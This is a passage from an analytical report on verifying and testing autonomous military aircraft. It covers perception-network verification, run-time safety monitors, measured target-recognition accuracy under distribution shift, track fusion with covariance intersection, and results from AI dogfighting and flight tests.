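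The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so they used the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when the network's estimates violate it. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft always stayed within its limits, but the probability of a stop approached 100% as the run grew longer. This happened more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. An aircraft flying in formation can't stop and wait as one on a taxiway can.

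The monitor also does not observe the taxiway independently. It relies on a known starting position and the model of how the aircraft responds to steering, so it could fail in a strong gust or on a slippery surface that the model leaves out.

### Putting a probability on the whole

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues calculated how likely the taxiing aircraft was to break its limits. They measured how often TaxiNet made each kind of mistake, separately for bright and dark pictures. Its heading estimates were right 91% of the time in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then combined these rates with a model of the controller and aircraft.

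The table gives the highest error probability over two consecutive stretches of 20 time steps each. These figures apply if there is at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts near the centre line and points roughly straight.

| Lighting | Highest probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
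| Bright and dark data pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. This is distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use differs from the data engineers used to train or test it.

Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. For suitable starting positions, the error probability is at most 30.6% per stretch, so over *k* stretches it is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, which is 84% for five stretches. The true probability may be much lower, but a bound this high isn't much help to a commander.

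The other case was a simulated model racing car that sensed the track with a laser. Its highest error probability was 34% for four left turns in a row, 7% for four right turns in a row, and zero for any number of straight sections. An engineer could use these figures to find the weak point, or to keep the car off tracks with left turns.

But the car's controller always had correct information about which kind of section the car was on, and the taxiway was only ever bright or dark. Watson and colleagues advised taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt".

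They also treated the measured mistake rates as exact. If a network makes 5 mistakes on 100 pictures, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) used such ranges in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* and had the computer assume the worst values within them. They then used data from a new environment to estimate how confident they could be that the network's mistake rates there fell within the same ranges.

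The method was tested in two simulations, neither involving an aircraft. In one, an agent had to reach a point in a square area without hitting two barriers, using noisy estimates of where the point was. When the agent started from the far corner, the method guaranteed success at least 69% of the time, at 95% confidence in the ranges. In the other, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, using pictures to judge its position. The guarantee was 99.9% from two favourable starting states.

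The check on new environments worked well for large changes. Four sets of data from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, while all ten from changed environments scored zero. In those ten, the agent's actual success rate had fallen from 100% to between 3% and 51%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether these should count as a new environment. Yet gradual changes, such as haze or a slightly dirty lens, are the ones people are most likely to miss. The overall score was also a median, so up to half of the locations could have scored lower.

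The guarantees also depend heavily on how finely the researchers divide up the space. In one comparison, halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed success rate from under 4% to over 99.9%, with no change to the agent. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a crude model rather than a bad system.

Each of the three studies covers a single vehicle. Watson and colleagues' taxiing model has 15 possible combinations of position and heading, so five such aircraft would have 15⁵ = 759,375, before counting messages, fuel or an enemy. For groups of aircraft, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* that a formation using cameras would settle into its intended shape if the vision errors stayed within bounds estimated from sample data. Keeping a shape is much simpler than sharing tracks and choosing targets, and the proof still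 depends on those bounds holding in flight.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty with run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches the aircraft and switches to a simple backup action when the aircraft nears a defined limit. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need a proof, so the main controller can be complex software such as a neural network, or even a human pilot.

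Fighters already have a system like this for pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 received it later. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it saved a student F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona.

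Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second, the system takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the recovery slows the descent by 30 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres during the delay and 100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres during the recovery, or about 217 metres in total. To stay above a floor of 150 metres, the system must switch at about 367 metres. The table shows how this height changes when one of the figures changes.

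| Condition | Height lost | Switching height |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 217 m | 367 m |
| The altitude reading may be 50 m too high | 217 m | 417 m |
| The delay is 1.5 seconds | 317 m | 467 m |
| The recovery manages only 20 m/s² | 300 m | 450 m |
| The aircraft sinks at 200 m/s | 767 m | 917 m |

The recovery must also allow for rising ground. The basic recovery takes 3.8 seconds, and at a forward speed of 250 metres per second the aircraft covers 950 metres in that time. If the ground slopes upward at 10%, it rises 95 metres over that distance.

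Engineers could allow for all of these at once, but the system would then interrupt a lot of safe flying, and pilots tend to switch off a safety system that annoys them. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Unnecessary recoveries matter less for an uncrewed jet, although one at the wrong moment could still spoil a mission.

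Like every other proof in this section, the guarantee holds only with certain conditions in place, here good altitude data, an accurate map, an aircraft that can still pull up and a switch that the complex software can't disable. The Air Force separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy, which suits this arrangement because a monitor in the flight software could overrule the mission software.

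Other aircraft complicate in-flight monitoring. A jet that pulls up to avoid the ground may climb into the path of another, and two jets that try to avoid each other at the same moment may both go the same way. Airliners avoid this by exchanging messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Jets in a formation could do the same, but their monitors would then depend on a radio link.

### Limits and judgements

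Altitude is well suited to in-flight monitoring because instruments can measure it independently of the software being monitored, engineers can state the limit as a number, and climbing is nearly always a safe response to flying too low. Distance from another aircraft is nearly as suitable, as long as the sensors or messages that supply it are reliable.

A monitor can't guarantee that a target is correct, because the aircraft has no instrument that measures "enemy". If the target is labelled wrongly, a monitor can give the wrong result, just as a hand-written rule can. Holding fire is usually the safe response, but not if the other aircraft is about to attack the fighter. Leahy and colleagues similarly point out that a monitor in a car can detect that the brakes have become weaker, but can't determine whether the car should stop, brake earlier or drive only in easier conditions.

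Engineers can sometimes turn part of a judgement into something they can check. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with a requirement that a self-driving car should identify pedestrians near a crossing. It translates this into a rule that the boxes the software draws around people may be no more than 10% larger than necessary. Testers can measure this on pictures where the pedestrians are already marked. In flight nobody has marked the enemy aircraft, so the software cannot check itself this way.

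A monitor can still limit the harm from a wrong judgement without detecting that the judgement is wrong. Commanders can restrict attacks to a certain area and period, forbid whole categories of target and require a person's approval. A jet with two missiles can make at most two wrong attacks before it lands, however bad its recogniser is. Hawkins and colleagues accept the general principle that backups which don't use machine learning can reduce how much engineers have to prove about the part that does.

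Geographic limits need margins, just as altitude limits do. A jet flying at 250 metres per second straight towards the edge of its area travels 125 metres during a 0.5-second delay. If it then turns with a sideways acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, it gets another 250² ÷ 30 ≈ 2,083 metres closer to the edge. It must begin the turn about 2.2 kilometres before the edge, and earlier still if an enemy might be interfering with its satellite navigation. Its missiles can fly much further than this margin, so the rule also has to cover the target's position, which is usually less certain than the jet's own.

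Inside the permitted area, the judgement is still necessary. Commanders could keep all friendly and civilian aircraft out, so a wrong label would do much less damage. That may be practical for a jet searching alone far ahead of everyone else. It is much harder for jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters, because the people they could hit by mistake are in the same airspace.

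## How well target recognition and shared tracks perform when measured

A monitor that can keep a jet above the ground can't check whether a target is an enemy. That identification depends on the recogniser and the shared track, so engineers have to measure how often these are wrong. Most published measurements come from images of ground vehicles and small drones, and very few come from one fighter observing another.

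### Two well-known figures

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence score was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

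The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered the score. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test on data from a different sensor, not use in the field.

The other figure concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images with AI. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60%, and 30% in snow. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, took these numbers from Bloomberg. There is no figure for soldiers in snow, so some of Maven's drop may reflect worse pictures. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a program could score 100% by calling every vehicle a tank.

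Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, said that in early 2022 its software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team then gathered new images and had companies retrain it (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). The 60% and 30% may therefore describe versions no longer in use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2022, now claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* to have improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That would reverse the 2024 result, but the agency gives no figure. It has also written criteria for the accuracy and reliability of such models, and had accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

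Most of the detailed figures published since 2024 are about speed and staffing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had once needed more than 2,000. This comparison doesn't measure how many of the labels were right. Recognition on board drones seems to be further behind. Manson reported that it had not been successful, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

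### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

Public datasets allow much more careful tests. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested neural networks that identify vehicles in aerial radar images. On MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for over 25 years, a modern network was right 99% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin border of ground, and retrained the network. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The ground around each vehicle was apparently similar in the training and test images, so the network could use it as a clue.

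A newer dataset has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right on 96.8% of new images of those scenes, but on only 22.8% of images of factories, city streets and woodland. When Shaya removed the background from both the training and test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore been causing errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images relied on the background even more.

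Viewing angle mattered about as much. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83–89% of the time at that angle. On average, accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. These results make Simpson's account more believable, since that test also involved a move from an oblique view to a steep one. The similarity between the 26% here and the 25% in Simpson's account is a coincidence.

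Shaya's most worrying result is that filling most of a library of known vehicles can make a network worse at recognising the types still missing. In one test, a network was trained on shallow-angle images of 40 vehicle types and steep-angle images of only 30 of them. At the steep angle, it correctly identified those 30 types 69% of the time and the other ten 9% of the time. With no steep-angle training images, it would have averaged 22%. The network labelled almost 90% of the steep-angle images of the ten types as one of the other 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the published results count only labels and don't include the network's confidence scores.

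A fairly simple partial remedy is to have software check the angle of each radar image, which the aircraft normally knows, against the angles in the library. If the closest one differs too much, the software can refer the image to a person. This can be done with the existing network, but someone must have time to look at the image.

### Weather, camouflage and unfamiliar cameras

Many studies of cameras report mean average precision (mAP), shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rises when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and draws accurate boxes around them, and falls when it raises false alarms. It is not the percentage of correct answers, and scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

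In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of small drones filmed from the ground. They compared a detector trained on clear pictures with one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones.

| Fog | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
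| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Level 1 (lightest) | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| Level 5 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| Level 8 | 3.8 | 24.3 |
| Level 10 (thickest) | 2.2 | 9.3 |

Even the lightest fog lowered the first detector's score by a third, which a test with only clear air and thick fog would not have shown. Most of the loss came from drones it no longer detected. The boxes it drew around the drones it did find were about as accurate as before. Training with fog improved scores a lot in moderate fog but lowered them by about five points in clear air. The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, so the test was harder than one with even fog. In even fog, the first detector still scored 11.4 at the thickest level.

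Camouflage has a similar effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*). It scored 86.6 on similar vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. They then used an image generator to add leaves, nets and other camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering the other score. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

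The generated images did not help with every type of camouflage. The average score for multi-spectral camouflage, which the generator drew poorly, fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although this difference could be due to chance. The score rose to 79.8 after the researchers gave the generator 14 real examples to learn from and used more of its images. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, mostly close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles in them were usually easy to see but hard to tell apart by type. A jet several kilometres away might not detect them at all.

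Cameras and viewpoints can also differ from those in the training data. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on infrared images from three collections of drone footage. It scored 63.3 on those collections, 50.8 on a fourth that looked similar, and 25.6 on a fifth filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

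Part of that last drop happened because the fifth collection was harder. Even after the researchers added real infrared images from it to the training data, the detector reached only 52.3. The detector's unfamiliarity with the collection therefore accounts for about 27 of the 38 points lost between 63.3 and 25.6. Converting ordinary colour photographs from the fifth collection into artificial infrared images recovered about 15 points. But one conversion method made the detector worse, because it shifted some vehicles within the images so that their labels no longer lined up.

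Software can also discard doubtful detections. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, simulated aerial pictures of a city in mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. In clear weather, 75% of the detections from a model trained in clear weather were right. In three weather mixtures, this fell to 35%, 16% and 50%. Adding learned rules that reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle, raised these figures to 62%, 54% and 65%. The rules can't recover objects the model never detected. In the worst mixture, the model found only 14% of the objects without the rules and 13% with them.

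### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose 1 object in 100 is a target, and a recogniser flags 95% of targets and 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16%, are right.

If half of the objects were targets, 95% of the same recogniser's alerts would be right. To reach 95% when only 1 object in 100 is a target, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2,000 non-targets.

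Accuracy figures from public datasets can be very misleading about how well a system will perform in a search. Every radar image in Shaya's tests contained a vehicle, so the tests didn't measure how often the network raises false alarms over empty ground. Ngu and colleagues' weather mixtures averaged at least 11 labelled objects per picture, far more than a jet would find over open sea.

A second sensor can make alerts more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and the software accepts only objects that both sensors flag, about 90 targets and 25 other objects remain. The share of correct alerts rises from 16% to 78%, although the pair misses ten targets where one sensor would miss five. If the second sensor makes the same mistakes as the first, or its report is only a copy of the first one, the share stays at 16%.

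### One report that arrives four times

Copies also make positions look more accurate than they are. Suppose the ground radar measures an aircraft's position with a typical error of 100 metres. The fighter receives one copy of this report from the radar itself, one from each of the two uncrewed jets and one from the command post. If its fusion software treats the four copies as independent measurements, it divides the error by the square root of four and calculates an error of 50 metres. The typical error is still 100 metres, because all four copies come from the same measurement.

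This false precision can make the software reject good data. Suppose another sensor, with a true error of 50 metres, places the aircraft 250 metres from the track. With the correct errors, the usual difference between the two positions would be about 112 metres, and 250 metres is about 2.2 times that. With the track's false 50-metre error, the usual difference would be only 71 metres, and 250 metres is 3.5 times that. Software that allows up to three times the usual difference would accept the new report using the correct errors, but open a second track for the same aircraft with the false one.

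The problem gets worse when members send estimates back and forth, which *State Estimation* (2026) calls circular reasoning. If two jets each start with a 100-metre error and take turns sending each other their latest estimate, the stated error after six messages is about 22 metres. Combining their two original measurements can only reduce the error to 71 metres.

### Covariance intersection and its price

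Ideally, every report would carry a record of where its data came from, and the software would remove duplicates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a related option, in which members send only what their new measurements add, not their whole estimates. But some members may use older message formats, and an ally may not want to reveal its sources.

Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates safely without knowing how they are related. Let *A* and *B* be the squares of the two stated errors, and *C* the square of the combined error. Ordinary fusion uses 1/*C* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*. Covariance intersection uses

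1/*C* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software chooses, usually to make the combined error as small as possible. The weights add up to 1, so a copied report can't count as extra evidence. Four copies of a report with a 100-metre error give a combined error of 100 metres.

Covariance intersection also discards real evidence. If four sensors measured a position with independent errors of 100 metres each, the correct combined error would be 50 metres, but covariance intersection would still give 100 metres. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this difference to not knowing the correlation, and treats it as a reason to measure the correlation. In one example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), the method's limit on the true error was correct but "very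 conservative".

Covariance intersection often loses less accuracy when two sensors see the target from different directions. Suppose one has an error of 20 metres north–south and 200 metres east–west, and the other has the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives an error of about 20 metres in both directions if the sensors are independent. Covariance intersection gives 28 metres, still far better than either sensor alone.

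Like ordinary fusion, covariance intersection relies on the stated errors being accurate. On a test range, engineers can compare the stated errors with the actual errors, calculated from the aircraft's true position. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends making this comparison continually and treating a persistent mismatch as a sign that the software does not account for a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise.

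### Late, missing and false data

The closest public experiments on shared sensing mostly involve cars. In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) describes this sharing as a way to make perception more accurate and robust. Vehicles can send raw data, partly processed data or finished detections. Sending finished detections takes less radio capacity but makes the results more uncertain.

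Suppose the fighter's own sensor locates an aircraft with an error of 100 metres, and one of the uncrewed jets sends an independent report with an error of 50 metres. Combining the two by ordinary fusion gives an error of about 45 metres, less than half the fighter's own.

Now suppose the jet's report is half a second old but the software treats it as current. At 300 metres per second, the other aircraft has moved 150 metres since the report. The combined position lags about 120 metres behind it, so the fighter would have had a more accurate position from its own sensor alone.

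A missing message should do less harm than a misleading one, because software that detects the gap can use the aircraft's own sensors instead. In the example, the fighter's error would go back to 100 metres. The gap may be hard to detect if the software keeps displaying an old track as though it were current.

Research on deliberately false data is newer. *CP-uniGuard* notes that researchers have studied delays, lost messages and position errors extensively, but only a few have considered dishonest participants. Some defences work in tests. *GCP* (2025) describes software that looks for data that is inconsistent across space or time. It succeeded 84.5% of the time in one simulated setting and protected several fusion systems. Each check took about 26 milliseconds, fast enough to finish before the next sensor reading.

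Even with the defence's 84.5% success rate, at least one of an opponent's ten attempts would get through about 81% of the time if each attempt were independent. The opponent may also adapt. *CP-Guard+* (2025), which describes another defence, reports tests that used a fixed set of attacks and did not include opponents who deliberately tried to avoid detection. It also warns that complex surroundings could cause false alarms. Excluding an honest member because of a false alarm removes useful data. If dishonest members are rare, most alarms could be false, for the same reason as in the target example.

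### What public data leaves out

Representative military data is often expensive or impossible to collect, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers. Stein and colleagues add that military datasets are often small and sensitive. Public studies therefore use substitutes such as civilian trucks, simulated cities and artificial fog. These studies are good evidence that recognisers can depend on the background or fail when a target appears at a new angle, but they can't show how often a particular military system does either.

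Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the relevant data is classified. Secret systems may perform considerably better than public ones, because they can combine several sensors and use intelligence about enemy equipment, as the F-35 does with its file of known radio emitters. They may also face a worse shortage of examples. Defense One pointed out that pictures of pedestrians from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

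In combat, an enemy can choose the angles and weather in which a recogniser is weakest, so its average accuracy is less useful. The soldiers who camouflaged the vehicles in Stein and colleagues' photographs were presumably hiding them from people and ordinary sensors, so an enemy who had studied that detector could probably lower its score further.

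## What simulations and flight tests have shown

Tests of recognisers and shared tracks mostly measure one step of a task. In a simulated or real flight, software has to carry out several steps in a row while other aircraft react to it. Most published flights involve a single uncrewed aircraft, and the organisations that ran them chose what to announce.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest to see how well software could fly an F-16 in a simulated dogfight (a fight between aircraft close enough to see each other). Pope, Ide and colleagues at Lockheed Martin built one of the eight finalists. They describe it and the contest's rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

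Two aircraft fought for up to 300 seconds in a simulation that scored aim and did not model shots. An aircraft lost health while it was inside a 2-degree-wide cone extending from its opponent's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The loss fell linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet also lost the fight.

Pope and colleagues' program had two layers. In the lower layer, three neural networks moved the simulated F-16's controls 50 times a second. Each was trained with a different reward to make it good at a particular part of the fight. A network above them chose which of the three flew at any moment. The program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament. The winning program also beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their matches.

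These were impressive results for a very restricted problem. The simulation gave each program the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health without any sensor noise, while the human pilots had to judge the opponent's movements from a simulator display. Accurate data matters a lot because the cone is so narrow. To hit an opponent 3,000 feet away, an aircraft must point within 1 degree of it, which is about 52 feet (16 metres) to either side. If the data on the opponent's position were off by more than that, the software could miss while calculating that it was on target. Real sensors are more accurate at short range, but a radar in the nose can't detect an opponent that has turned in behind the aircraft.

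Of the steps from detection to assessment, the programs had to handle planning and flying. The simulator did the detecting, recognising and tracking for them, and nobody had to approve an attack.

### Flying the software in a real F-16

In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force moved this kind of software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew different programs on it over several days. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more.

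In these flights, the X-62A, a real aircraft, used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported no major problems, only "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe these differences, which would have been some of the most useful findings because they would help engineers judge how far to trust later simulation results.

The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average, according to Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Revising software quickly is a good use of a research aircraft, but the 21 flights did not all test the same system.

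In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the AI but did not have to during the dogfights. Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, so it doesn't show how often pilots intervened over all 21 flights.

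The Washington Times (2024) reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a December 2023 remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, about DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters: "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". This remark is the closest thing to a result, but it is weak evidence about the September flights because Kendall did not say how many fights there were or whether they took place in the air or in a simulator.

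For most purposes, AI's speed advantage over human pilots is smaller than Kendall suggested. He thought speed was the main advantage, because a very good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and AI might take a microsecond. But the AlphaDogfight programs received new data only every 20 milliseconds, so responding faster than that would not have helped them. If an uncrewed jet relies on a track that arrived over a radio link two seconds ago, the delay in the data matters far more than how fast the jet decides.

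The safety record probably matters more than the score. According to The Washington Times, the program that won in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The X-62A team trained and tested its programs to follow such rules, including collision avoidance, a clear line of fire and limits on the aircraft's manoeuvres. It did this without formal proofs, which were not yet available for this kind of software. The flights showed that a learned program could fly close to another aircraft without an accident while a trained pilot was ready to take over.

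A smaller test on the X-62A has a clearer published result. In September 2024, a team tested Guardrails, software that changes a pilot's commands when they would take the aircraft past a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in which a human pilot flew the aircraft and sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. It reports success on all 14 test points. Because this count includes attempts as well as successes, outsiders can use it to estimate how high the failure rate might be. If these were independent trials of the same kind, 14 successes would support 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19%.

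### Giving the software a real sensor

For several years, the X-62A's tests left out some of the hardest parts of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors, fly in contested environments, or face uncooperative opponents. The crewed F-16 in the 2023 dogfights therefore presumably shared its position with the X-62A, which an enemy would not do.

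In 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat, and AI used the pod's data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The intercepted aircraft included a T-38, a crewed training jet, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

This is a big step beyond AlphaDogfight because an infrared sensor measures direction well but usually gives a poor estimate of distance. Judging the software's reliability requires knowing how many attempts the 27 successes took. If there were 27 attempts, testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions was below about 11%. If there were 40, the software failed about a third of the time.

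The US Air Force has also begun modifying ordinary F-16s for AI control under the VENOM programme. DARPA reported that the team automated the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. Tests are difficult to repeat with the only X-62A in existence, and having more aircraft of a standard type should make this easier.

### Why a simulation needs its own validation

No air force can rehearse a war against dozens of modern enemy fighters and missile batteries on a test range. F-35 crews had to show how well the aircraft worked in realistic combat during operational testing, so the United States built the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots there sit in simulated F-35 cockpits and fly together against simulated enemies.

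The F-35 simulator was years late. Pilots finished 64 required trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the aircraft in March 2024. By then the manufacturer had delivered many hundreds of them.

Part of the difficulty was that a simulator needs its own verification and validation. Testers can validate it by simulating a past flight and comparing the two on when each aircraft detected the other or how far a missile passed from its target.

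Running a poor simulation more often does not make it more accurate. Suppose a simulation wrongly assumes clear air and predicts that a formation will detect an enemy 90% of the time, when the true figure in cloud is 70%. After a million runs, the usual margin of error would be about 0.06 percentage points either side of 90%. That margin covers only chance variation between runs, not the 20-point error caused by assuming clear air.

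Testers need simulations for battles they cannot stage in flight, but those simulations are the hardest to validate. Testers can compare a simulation with a flight involving four friendly jets and two aircraft playing the enemy, but not with one involving 40 real enemy aircraft, so a simulation that matches every available flight can still be wrong about a war. They also rely on intelligence to model the enemy's radars and missiles.

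A program trained in a simulator tries millions of actions and may find one that works only because of an error in the model. If the simulated F-16 could turn slightly more tightly at low speed than the real one, the program might come to depend on that turn. Flight tests can reveal such errors, which is a good reason to fly a program early, as the X-62A team did.

Still, simulation is very useful for finding faults. If a formation fails in a simulator because two jets keep swapping tasks, engineers can fix that before anyone risks an aircraft. A success is harder to interpret, because something the model left out could still make the formation fail in flight.

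### From one aircraft to a network

Success in a dogfight provides little evidence about how a network will perform. The AlphaDogfight programs had no teammates, received no orders and sent no messages. The five-member formation has ten pairs that could exchange data, and in any pair, one member might send a report late or use a label differently from the other.

A teammate also changes the problem a learned program has to solve. Turning towards an opponent may be the best choice for a jet flying alone but a poor one for two jets if both do it and leave another opponent uncovered. DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme is meant to address this by studying combat with several AI-controlled aircraft that have only partial information.

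The first public flight tests of the network itself were much simpler. Lockheed Martin (2018) announced a series of them at China Lake, California, under DARPA's SoSITE programme. A ground station, a C-12 transport aircraft, a flying test bed and another test aircraft exchanged data through the STITCHES translation software. The team also connected cockpit simulators on the ground to live aircraft in real time, and linked the F-35's radar to DARPA's target recognition software.

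These tests showed that STITCHES could carry messages between real aircraft, including over older data links, and not just between programs on one workstation. According to Lockheed Martin, they also showed how connecting the systems shortens the time from data to decision, but the announcement gives no times with or without the connection. It also doesn't give the share of messages that arrived late or lost information, so it can't support a claim that the network was reliable.

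A larger exercise followed from 31 August to 4 September 2020, with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. It tried out parts of the Advanced Battle Management System, the US Air Force's project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. One part was Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), DARPA's software for helping a commander assign tasks to forces from different services.

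DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes how ACK worked in a scenario with incoming cruise missiles. ACK analysed thousands of options and recommended a set of sensors, weapons and supporting units, and a plan for commanding them. The mission commander then made the choice. ACK sent the plan to an emergency management program and to a fire-control system on the ground, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and direct the interception. STITCHES handled the communication between the machines.

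This came closer to a kill web than anything in 2018, because the software chose among members that belonged to different organisations. It also required persuading people from those organisations to connect their systems. Getting software approved and running on a secure network can easily take longer than writing it, but DARPA staff did it within days.

The number of options ACK generated does not show whether its recommendations were good. One test would be to give the same attacks to commanders with and without ACK, and compare how many missiles each group stopped and how many interceptors it used. Software can rank thousands of options quickly but badly if it has the wrong range for a missile or lacks data showing that a fighter is short of fuel, and a commander with only seconds to choose would have little chance to notice the error.

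### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft tests of 2026

The US Air Force began its 2026 tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in February with flights that tried out different companies' mission software. It then moved on to exercises, controlling the aircraft from a fighter, and missile firings. One prototype crashed in April.

| Event | Task | What people did | Live and simulated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
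| Mission software flights, February | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A follow commands from different mission software | On the YFQ-42A flight, an operator on the ground switched the software on and sent commands | Live aircraft carrying out test tasks |
| Edwards exercise, spring | YFQ-44A flies a series of sorties | Airmen from the experimental unit ran the sorties and helped maintain the jet | Live aircraft, inert munition |
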